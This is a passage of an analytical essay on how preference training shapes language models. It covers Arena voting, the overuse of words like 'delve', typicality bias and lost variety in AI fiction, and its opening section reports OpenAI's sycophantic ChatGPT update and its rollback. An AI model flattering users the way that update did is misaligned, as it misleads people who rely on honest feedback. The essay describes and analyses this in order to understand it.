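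OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk at length with the model, which it informally called "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but their worries were about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release, although its published principles for model behavior included avoiding it.

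OpenAI launched the update despite the unease of a few specialists, because users in the trial had responded well. It later said that the decision was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

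OpenAI then promised to treat behavior and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a release, even when user trials looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

The testers were right in this case, and the user trial was misleading. We can't tell from one case how often testers' vague unease is justified, because the public seldom hears about updates that seemed slightly off and then caused no trouble. The testers were also OpenAI staff applying OpenAI's principles, so their judgments didn't depend on users' clicks but weren't independent of the company. Users also helped expose the mistake, since their feedback after launch was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. A person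 may enjoy being told that a plan is brilliant and notice only days later that the model praises every plan that way.

### How independent users' votes are

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defended voting by citing more than 240,000 votes on varied requests and reporting good agreement between the site's visitors and expert raters. Visitors also choose what to ask, which makes the votes more realistic than a test a laboratory writes for itself. No employer screens them for agreement with its researchers, whereas OpenAI did screen the labelers who trained InstructGPT.

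Surge AI is much less favorable to Arena. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent, including one for an answer that made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human judgements of model output, so it gains if companies distrust free ones. Its disagreement doesn't prove the voters wrong where the choice was a matter of taste, though anyone can check what Dorothy says.

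Arena's visitors come fairly close to an independent standard for a model trained only on hired raters' choices, because they played no part in the training and apply their own criteria. If they also prefer the model, its appeal extends beyond those raters. Their preference is stronger evidence of wider appeal than OpenAI had from InstructGPT's held-out labelers.

Much of that advantage disappears once developers train on Arena data or use Arena scores to choose between versions. Developers can already do both, and Wen and colleagues had used Arena votes to train one of their reward models. New visitors are still outside the laboratory, but they judge a model that earlier visitors' preferences helped to shape. The users in OpenAI's trial were in much the same position, because other ChatGPT users had supplied the clicks.

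More votes from the same visitors cannot fix this, but the damage can be small or large and probably varies between companies. Researchers could estimate it by showing Arena's requests and answers to readers with no connection to the site and comparing those readers' ranking with Arena's. If companies that had tested many private versions fell furthest in the new ranking, their Arena scores had probably come to depend on the taste of the site's visitors.

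## "Delve": tracing a model's favourite words to its raters

LMArena's style control estimated how much an answer's length contributes to its votes, and linguists have tried something similar with single words. Language models use certain words far more often than people do, and the best known is "delve".

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tracked the rise of "delve" in 26.7 million scientific abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. The researchers excluded words that had risen for obvious reasons, such as "omicron", and kept 21 with no obvious cause that ChatGPT also used more than human scientists did, including "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

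These words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific preprints than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just repeating its training text. Raters were an obvious possible cause, because if they slightly favored answers containing "intricate", RLHF would have made the word more common.

### One model before and after training

To test this, researchers need the same model before and after it learns from preferences. OpenAI had released no such pair for ChatGPT, but Meta had published two versions of its small model Llama 3.2-3B, the base model (Base) and one with further training that includes DPO (Instruct).

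Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, took 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before large language models were in wide use, and dropped the very short ones. They split each of the remaining 9,853 in half and had Llama Base and Llama Instruct continue from the first half. They then used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and chatty remarks, which left about 2.3 million words by Base and 2.2 million by Instruct.

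| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million means that Base used a word only once or twice, so the exact size of these increases is unreliable. But "nuanced" went from one or two uses to more than a hundred, which is unlikely to be chance. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct's text stayed on that subject while Base's drifted away from it. The method therefore picks up some words because Instruct stays on topic better, as well as words that reflect its style.

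The researchers also compared Instruct's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and used all but one of them more often than the human scientists did. For these words, the training after Base moved the model away from how scientists write.

### A preference of 52.4 percent

Juzek and Ward next asked whether people like such words. They gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase from Base to Instruct, divided by a thousand. "Nuanced" scores about 8.3, "revolutionize" scores about 1.2, and "of", which rose by 2 percent, scores almost zero. An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores.

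They reduced 50 other PubMed abstracts to keywords and had Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They threw out abstracts that were too long or too short, and any that contained "delve" or another word from their 2024 list, since readers might recognize those words as signs of AI. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts from each set and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The high-scoring abstracts in these pairs averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and the two groups were almost equal in length.

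The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, each of whom chose between the two abstracts in up to 20 pairs. Because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited from countries there where English is an official or widely used language. Ninety percent of the participants came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia.

Raters chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward report that a result this lopsided would occur less than one time in a hundred if people had no preference. Their calculation treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, but they were not. Each pair received about 135 ratings, so if one abstract was clearer than its partner, that would push all 135 ratings toward it.

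The researchers also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4 percent, with a z score (the distance from a reference value, in standard errors) of 33.2. But that score measures the distance from zero, and people without a preference would choose each side 50 percent of the time. Measured from 50 percent, the z score is about 1.5, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in eight. The experiment is consistent with a small preference for these words but doesn't establish one.

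The word "nuanced" adds so many points that pairs in which the higher-scoring abstract included it had by far the widest score gaps. Participants chose the abstract with "nuanced" only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for the higher-scoring abstract in the other pairs. If the scores captured raters' taste, the preference should have been strongest where the gaps were widest. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards. They suggest that the word may have stuck out and put readers off, and they ask for more data.

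Juzek and Ward also discarded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8 percent. Most had missed an instruction hidden in the text to click on a particular button, while others had answered too fast or finished too few pairs. The researchers say this rate is normal for such studies, and removing careless answers is sensible when the aim is to learn what attentive readers like. But they also suspect that hurried raters use certain words as a shortcut to judging quality. If so, they may have excluded the people most likely to do this.

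### How a small preference could grow

If the 52.4 percent preference is real, it changes only about one choice in 40, too few for any rater to notice. Training could still turn it into a habit, because the ideal model under RLHF multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is usually small.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Suppose the old model was equally likely to write either abstract. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the preferred one by exp(0.96), or about 2.6, so the new model writes it 72 percent of the time. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 120, and the new model writes the preferred abstract more than 99 percent of the time.

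This example illustrates the ideal case and is not Juzek and Ward's estimate, since they measured neither Llama's rewards nor its β. A reward model might also fail to detect such a slight preference among its raters' noisier choices. But the example shows that a model can overuse a word its raters only slightly prefer. Training could amplify a slight preference for a stock image in a short story in the same way.

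The experiment's result for "nuanced" also counts against the explanation it was meant to support. Instruct used the word about 84 times as often as Base, but the tastes measured in the experiment would have made Llama use it less. Abstracts containing "nuanced" were preferred 46.6 percent of the time, which corresponds to a negative reward gap. With β at 0.1, that gap would make those abstracts about a quarter as likely, relative to their partners, as they had been.

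Juzek and Ward's suggestion could reconcile the hypothesis with a dislike of "nuanced", since raters may have liked the word when Meta trained Llama and tired of it once it became a sign of AI writing. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test with new participants, because researchers can count a liking for a word as evidence that raters taught it to the model and attribute a dislike to what readers have seen since training.

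### Which part of the training was responsible

Preference training is only one of the differences between Base and Instruct, because Meta also trained Instruct on example answers, software tool use and safety. Juzek and Ward considered preferences the most plausible cause because nobody had shown that the other steps lead to overused words. Their 2024 study has the same limitation. It found that Llama 2's chat version predicted ChatGPT's abstracts more easily than human ones, while the base version predicted both about equally well. Training on example answers could also have produced that difference.

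Later work makes this problem more serious. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46 percent of the replies were "serendipity". Parikh then looked for the source in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a separate copy available from each stage of training. The base model never picked the word in 199 tries. After training on example answers, the model picked it 14 percent of the time. That fell to 7 percent after preference training with DPO, and then to 2 percent after reinforcement learning. The example answers introduced the habit, and preference training weakened it.

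Parikh's result shows that a model can acquire a favorite word before it learns anything from preferences. But a one-word reply is very different from a scientific abstract, and two smaller open models never said "serendipity" at any stage. Separate copies of OLMo from each training stage would let researchers repeat Juzek and Ward's first test and see when "nuanced" appears. Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a strong option for future work.

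It is also unclear how far findings from a small open model apply to ChatGPT. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines the overuse of "not X, but Y" sentences in Mandarin. Human writers used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times. Ten of twelve open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used it less than 0.5 times. Some of the twelve had been through DPO, so preference training doesn't always produce this overuse.

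*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is named after the rhetorical figure of correcting oneself, and it attributes models' overuse of one such sentence pattern mainly to RLHF. It argues that if preferences can make a model overuse a word, they can also make it overuse a construction, and it cites Juzek and Ward's 2024 study in support. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference. It compares human writing with the output of fully trained models, so it cannot show at what stage of training the pattern appeared.

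### Readers' reaction to "delve" itself

Juzek and Ward kept "delve" out of their 2025 experiment because of what happened in a 2024 study. In that study, GPT-3.5 wrote pairs of abstracts, each pair for the same paper, with several of the 21 suspect words in one abstract and none in the other. The researchers recruited 201 people in India to choose between them. In half of the pairs, the version with suspect words used "delve" in its first sentence.

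Participants chose the version without the suspect words about 58 percent of the time on those pairs. On the other pairs they very slightly favoured the suspect words, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers think some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT.

They also acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that GPT-3.5 had to use the words it was given when writing the abstracts, whether or not those words fitted. One abstract, about blood pressure after spinal injuries, uses "delves into" and ends with the claim that its findings "surpass previous knowledge". The other version uses "explores" and doesn't include that claim, so a reader could prefer it without having any opinion about "delve".

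The two experiments therefore provide no evidence that raters ever liked "delve". ChatGPT's heavy use of the word may not have lasted. When the researchers repeated the writing task with the newer GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have reacted to the overuse, though the change could also come from their method.

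### Whether the raters' English is to blame

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that someone had emailed him proposing a project, and he took the word "delve" in the email as a sign of ChatGPT. More than 17 million people saw the post. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT existed.

Nine days later Alex Hern of *The Guardian* proposed a link between the two. He wrote that companies hire workers in Africa to train their models and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. In his account, the workers supplied examples in their own English, and the model learned to write "slightly like an African".

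Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, disputes this and objects to Hern's use of the word "indignity" for the resemblance. In a large collection of online news, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.68 times per million in 2023. Rates were highest in places such as Malaysia, India and Hong Kong, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top.

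This is a reason to doubt Hern's claim but doesn't test it directly, because he was writing about business English. The collection also runs to the present, so the differences between countries may partly reflect how much their journalists now use AI. For their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward had checked samples of English from around the world and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But most of those samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" occurs about once per million words in Wikipedia. At that rate, a sample would contain one or two examples, too few to show that one country uses the word twice as much as another.

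If the news figures are right, they are stronger evidence against an African origin than against the general idea that raters' English affected the model's word choice. Filipino and Bangladeshi workers were the largest groups among the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey, and "delve into" is common in several Asian varieties of English.

Other features of African English did not carry over into ChatGPT's replies. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), annotators counted features typical of different varieties of English in people's prompts and in ChatGPT's replies. Omitted articles, as in "do traditional wedding", fell from 11.5 in the Nigerian prompts to 0.5 in the replies, and from 31.5 to 2.5 for Kenyan English. The workers' instructions may be one reason. Ugwuanyi cites interviews in which data workers in countries including Kenya, Nigeria and India described strict quality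 rules, based on Western norms, that discouraged their own ways of using English.

Hern was also writing about examples that workers supplied, whereas Juzek and Ward's participants chose between finished texts. OpenAI's labelers did both jobs for InstructGPT. A worker's vocabulary could enter a model through the example answers even if no rater preferred it, and Parikh's result for "serendipity" is a reason to check this possibility.

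### A Kenyan writer's explanation

In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, the writer Marcus Olang writes that a proposal he had worked on for days came back with a request for "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. He agrees that his style is like ChatGPT's, since both use balanced sentences, linking phrases and groups of three. But he traces his own to the composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam, and he doesn't mention hired raters.

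Pupils spent years preparing for this exam paper. They learned to open a story with a proverb and return to it at the end, and they filled exercise books with "wow words" to replace plain verbs like "walked". Olang sees this English as an inheritance from colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters. ChatGPT was trained on books, legal documents and academic papers, and he thinks it came to associate the same formality with authority. That would give the two styles a common source, with neither copied from the other.

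His account explains where a model could have learned these words, but not why the two versions of Llama differ. Instruct was built from Base, which had already been trained on a vast body of text. Base rarely wrote "nuanced" when continuing the same abstracts, so something after that stage made the words common.

Olang's schooling suggests why models might overuse impressive words. He calls his teachers "our original algorithms" because they rewarded a display of vocabulary and their pupils learned to provide it. A rater hurriedly comparing two unfamiliar abstracts might also reward impressive vocabulary, wherever the rater grew up. The overuse would then come from how people judge when they are rushed and have little to do with the raters' regional English.

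### What is known about who the raters were

The evidence about hiring is more limited than the public argument suggests. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labelers covers 19 people who worked on a model that came before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward also cite a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, on ChatGPT, but their work was to make it less toxic, not to choose the better-written answer.

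More recently, the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) described hundreds and sometimes thousands of advertisements for "AI tutors" in South Africa. Some ask for language skills, including one from the recruiter Mindrift for a "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor". The journalists Arends and Cleary found that more than 5,770 of Mindrift's postings shared only 238 titles, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of jobs. Neither report identifies the people whose choices trained ChatGPT or Llama.

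The claim that Nigerian or Kenyan raters gave ChatGPT its vocabulary is therefore an inference from general hiring patterns. Juzek and Ward also had to guess at the raters' background, so they recruited in India for one study and mostly in Africa for the next.

Their 2025 experiment also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so they could not tell whether region affected the result. They mention age as another possibility, because raters tend to be young and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same pairs of abstracts to younger and older readers in Nairobi, Manila and London, and giving some of them only a few seconds to choose. If the preference appeared in all three cities but only among the hurried readers, the cause would be time pressure. They would need more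 than the original 30 pairs, as well as more readers, because the result could again depend on a few abstracts that happened to be clearer than their partners.

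## Fiction by DeepSeek-R1 and an unreleased OpenAI model: repeated effects and lost variety

Researchers can count a model's favorite words, but its habits of imagery and plot are harder to measure, and readers disagree about whether those habits are faults. One such disagreement began on 11 March 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a short story by an unreleased OpenAI model. He had asked for a metafictional story, one that draws attention to its own invention, about AI and grief. *They Took MY Job?*, by thezvi, reproduces the post, in which Altman wrote that this was the first time AI writing had "really struck" him and that the model "got the vibe of metafiction so right".

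The story's narrator is a language model. It begins by admitting what its instructions are, then invents a grieving woman and calls her Mila because in its training data the name appears alongside poems about snow and recipes for bread.

*The Guardian* published the story the next day as "A Machine-Shaped Hand", alongside a response by the novelist Jeanette Winterson, *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful* (2025). Winterson found the story moving and admired its recognition of what it could not understand. She proposed thinking of AI as "alternative intelligence". *Literature Is Not a Vibe*, an essay in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, called her case for the story's literary value unconvincing. In *ArtReview*, Santiago Cortes wrote that the most real thing about the story was how "desperate" it was to be liked. *MFA vs. LLM* argued that nobody would have cared about the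 story if it had appeared in a literary magazine under a human name.

An editor could test that last claim by reading the story without knowing who wrote it, but nobody seems to have done this. Altman's praise was also relative, and Ingram points out in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* that it may reflect poorly on the company's earlier chatbots. The public saw only one story and wasn't told how many others the model had written or how similar they were.

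### The same effects in DeepSeek-R1

The blogger nostalgebraist compared the story with fiction by DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. He found the same effects in both models' fiction, even though rival companies had made them. Both models crowd their prose with what science-fiction writers call the "eyeball kick", a detail meant to produce an instant, striking picture. They also join abstract nouns to concrete ones, treat objects as if they had feelings, and reuse a small set of words. R1 did this even when asked to write in other authors' styles.

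In one of several examples from the opening of the OpenAI story, the narrator hears its constraints "humming like a server farm at midnight". Constraints are abstract and make no sound, so the simile gives them one. But server farms hum all day, so "midnight" adds atmosphere without making the sound easier to imagine.

The same sentence describes the hum as "powered by someone else's need", using an abstract noun where a reader expects "electricity". I would defend this phrase if the narrator were a person, and it also works for a machine, which runs only because somebody wants something from it.

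The cursor on the screen is, for the reader, "the small anxious pulse of a heart at rest". This sounds exact, but a pulse that is both anxious and at rest is hard to picture. The phrase can make sense, since someone sitting still can be anxious, but the reader has to work that out.

The objection to these phrases is that such effects occur too often and depend too little on the subject. None of the phrases would ruin a story, and poets have always written like this. The prompt may explain some of the effects. Scale AI, which gave Altman's prompt to other models, cautioned that a single short request with few details brings out a model's default choices. This explains R1's habits less well, because R1 kept the same style even when users asked for a named author's. Nostalgebraist read closely and collected examples, which can identify a habit but can't measure how much more common it is than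 in human fiction.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about its training

Nostalgebraist attributes this to both companies optimizing their models for naive judgments of literary quality. A reader with little experience of literary fiction may take a striking image as a sign of good writing, and a model rewarded by such readers would learn to put one in every sentence.

This is a conjecture. Altman's post gives no information about how OpenAI trained its model, and DeepSeek's paper about R1 supports the idea only in part. Most of R1's reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers. Near the end, DeepSeek added a reward model for helpfulness, trained on about 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, chose the better answer in each pair. The paper describes no separate reward for literary quality.

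R1 therefore did learn from preferences, but those preferences came directly from another model, V3. V3's preferences may have come from people, in which case naive human judgments could have influenced R1 indirectly. R1 also learned from example answers that included creative writing, and it could have picked up its imagery from them.

### Why ratings of single stories miss repetition

Whoever the judge is, the usual way of scoring doesn't measure variety, because a reward model scores one answer at a time. Suppose two stories both score 5. A model that always writes the first has the same average as one that alternates between them. If the first scores 5.1 instead, a model gets the highest possible average by writing only that story, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

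Comparing stories in pairs doesn't help much against repetition. If both stories are about lighthouse keepers, the winner will be too. A magazine editor reading a hundred submissions would notice how many were about lighthouse keepers, but no single rater reads a hundred stories by one model.

### How a taste for familiar text could narrow a model

This blind spot explains why repetition isn't penalized. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that training might also actively produce it, because raters have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to prefer familiar text independently of its quality. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to think text that is easy to process is truer and better.

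To measure familiarity, the researchers use the probability that a base model assigns to a text. They then write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log P_base(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well answer y does what prompt x requires, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Under RLHF, the ideal model multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. If training starts from the base model, the bias contributes a factor of exp((α/β) · log P_base). Since exp(k · log P) equals P to the power k, this factor is P_base to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the old probability gives

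P_new(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and ε(x) disappears in the rescaling.

Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a story has two equally good continuations, which the base model writes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.1, the power is 5. Raising the probabilities to that power gives about 0.078 and 0.010, which rescale to 0.88 and 0.12. Without the bias, they would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4.

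The effect can be larger when there are more options. If a base model gives a heroine one name 19 percent of the time and nine other names 9 percent each, a power of 5 raises the first name's share to 82 percent. The name only has to be the one raters find most familiar, even if they don't think it is better.

Preference training usually starts from an instruction-trained model, so the bias multiplies that model's probabilities by P_base to the power α/β. The bias still favors familiar text, but it acts on whatever variety remains after training on the example answers.

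### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. Using two base models to measure probability, they estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

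This is good evidence that raters favored typical answers, but equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the more typical one may also have been clearer. The raters also weren't judging fiction. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of those datasets, and another mixed different kinds of annotation, so the results don't all concern human taste.

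The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers fitted them to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole text. In a 500-token story, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.001 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.01 (compared with about 1.3 for a 20-token joke), so the continuations at 0.6 and 0.4 would hardly change. A bias this small could still favor one general style of story over another, because small differences add up over hundreds of words, but it would not by itself make a model choose the same name every time.

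### Asking for several stories at once

The researchers also tested verbalized sampling, a remedy that requires no retraining. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and according to the theory, the model should then come closer to the base model's range.

One of their prompts asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print from ordinary requests, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

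People recruited through Prolific rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

| Kind of text | One per request | Several per request | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for several produced almost all of the improvement. The probabilities seem to matter more for stories and poems, though the gains are modest. Quality scores for poems stayed about the same, but they came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not people.

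*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favorable results for asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for many answers covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities, while a similar request that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2 percent. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities did slightly better. These questions are very different from requests for stories, but the results are a reason to doubt that asking for probabilities is especially good at restoring a base model's variety. The three stories about Elara do show that the model still had a range that the ordinary request didn't bring out.

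### The same model before and after training

Zhang and colleagues tested how training affects variety by having versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write poems. They scored variety by how far apart the poems were in meaning, with 100 percent as the maximum. The base model scored 45.4 percent, the version trained on example answers scored 20.8 percent, and the version further trained on preferences with DPO scored 10.8 percent. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but about 70 percent of the total loss occurred during the earlier training on example answers.

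Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran a larger comparison of versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of its training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt and estimated how many distinct answers each set contained. For stories, the base model averaged 6.9 distinct answers, and the two fully trained versions averaged about 2.6.

GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The trained versions probably were better, since base models often wander away from a request, but a test that compares one story with another doesn't measure lost variety. Some of that lost variety must have consisted of failed stories. For mathematics and code, the researchers could measure how much variety disappeared along with the wrong answers. They couldn't do the same for stories,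 which have no answer key.

Counting different words would not have revealed the loss either. On the story task, the version called Think, which reasons before it answers, learned to tell similar stories in different words. Its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The two trained versions lost variety at different stages. This table shows variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's, averaged across all 15 tasks in the study.

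| Version | Example answers | DPO | Later reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's developers trained it on about 2.3 million example answers from just two models, one of them DeepSeek-R1. Instruct continued from Think's first stage with examples from a wider range of sources, and regained some variety before DPO reduced it again. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method. Because Instruct started from a model that had already lost variety, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data.

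Think's training also shows how habits could pass from one model to another without any new rater approving them. If R1 often uses certain images, a model that imitates millions of its answers can learn to use them too. Similar fiction from rival companies' models would then be weak evidence that the companies' raters had similar tastes. Even the preferences used for Instruct came partly from GPT models.

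One group of Olmo versions was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without example answers or DPO. These versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety on the story task, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. Their training included no reward for creative writing, so this doesn't prove that better stories must be more alike.

### Elias and the lighthouse

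The Tulu poems and Olmo stories don't explain why models settle on one subject rather than another. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace a particular set of subjects to its source. They gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent. More than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

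The words the models repeat aren't common in their training text, so frequency there doesn't explain the repetition. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels and between 2.2 and 4 times per million in samples of the web text used to train OLMo 3's base model.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the typicality theory, in which training pushes a model toward whatever is most common. The theory itself allows for this because it concerns how probable a text is after a given prompt. A base model might rarely mention lighthouses overall and still favor them when asked for a story with no further details. Giving the same five requests to OLMo 3's base model and counting the lighthouses could test this.

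These words were more common in the later training data, but still infrequent. Hamilton and Mimno found that about 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 percent among the stories used as example answers, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) treats this as tracing the pattern all the way to its source, which goes further than the evidence because nobody retrained the model without those stories to see whether the name Elias disappeared.

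The higher share in the DPO data doesn't show that the preferences favored lighthouses either, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning story in each pair. If the losing stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO wouldn't be expected to make lighthouses more common. Counting the words in both the winning and losing stories would be an easy way to test this.

They suggest that safety training is responsible. Many of the other stories in the data were fan fiction or had adult content, and a model that learns to avoid both has fewer subjects left. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias is still available because it doesn't infringe copyright or offend anyone. They leave this idea for future work, but if it is right, developers' restrictions would explain the story the models repeat better than raters' tastes do.

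### Stories by models of 2026

A four-word request leaves almost everything to the model. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) gave models much more guidance in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The resulting collection has more than 61,000 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

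Language models then described every story by 304 features, such as whether it jumps around in time or how much its hero's choices affect the ending. On a sample of 240 of these judgments, people agreed well with the model (average kappa 0.84). A classifier using 257 narrative features and no style features told human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 percent on a measure that balances the two groups.

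Some of the differences resemble the habits nostalgebraist described. The models conveyed emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors in 81 percent of stories, compared with 38 percent for human authors. They named an emotion outright in 8 percent, compared with 29 percent for human authors. Their narrators explained the theme in 77 percent of stories, compared with 52 percent for human authors. The models also used fewer subplots and fewer jumps in time.

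These percentages describe a difference in style. A story that states its theme isn't necessarily worse, and a rater in a hurry might even appreciate it. But stories by the same model were also more alike than the human stories. On average, a human story lay 22 percent farther from the center of the human group than an AI story did from the center of its own model's group. This compares many human authors with one model at a time, and a single novelist's stories might cluster just as tightly. The comparison still matters to someone who reads a lot of AI fiction, since one model may be writing for millions of people.

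Russell and colleagues also found that the human story was the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8 percent of prompts, compared with the 16.7 percent expected by chance. They measured how unusual each story was by its distance from its nearest neighbors in the collection. Because models wrote five of every six stories, human stories that differed from the models' would look more unusual even if they were no more varied among themselves.

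The shared prompts are a further complication, because five models following the same outline will produce some of the same features. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) tries to separate the features a prompt calls for from those the models share anyway. It also cautions that StoryScope's features for perspective don't fully capture who tells a story and whose point of view limits what the reader learns.

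The models of early 2026 still clearly lacked variety. Hamilton and Mimno used smaller models available that April, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and observed that larger models in the same families wrote similar stories. Surface habits can change faster. For example, Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em-dashes. When they had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and purple prose, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent, so most of the narrative habits remained. Neither study counted abstract nouns joined to concrete ones or covered models released later in the year.

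## General readers and trained writers judge the same texts

A classifier can distinguish a model's stories from human ones, but readers may not mind the difference. To find out, researchers hide who wrote each text and ask people what they think of it. The results depend a great deal on whether they ask general readers or trained writers.

### General readers on their own

In an early test using poetry, Porter and Machery (2024, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the styles of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. They mixed these poems, without selecting the best, with real ones by the same poets. Participants guessed whether a person or a model had written each poem and were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, other participants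 rated the AI poems higher overall, though people gave poems lower ratings when told that AI had written them.

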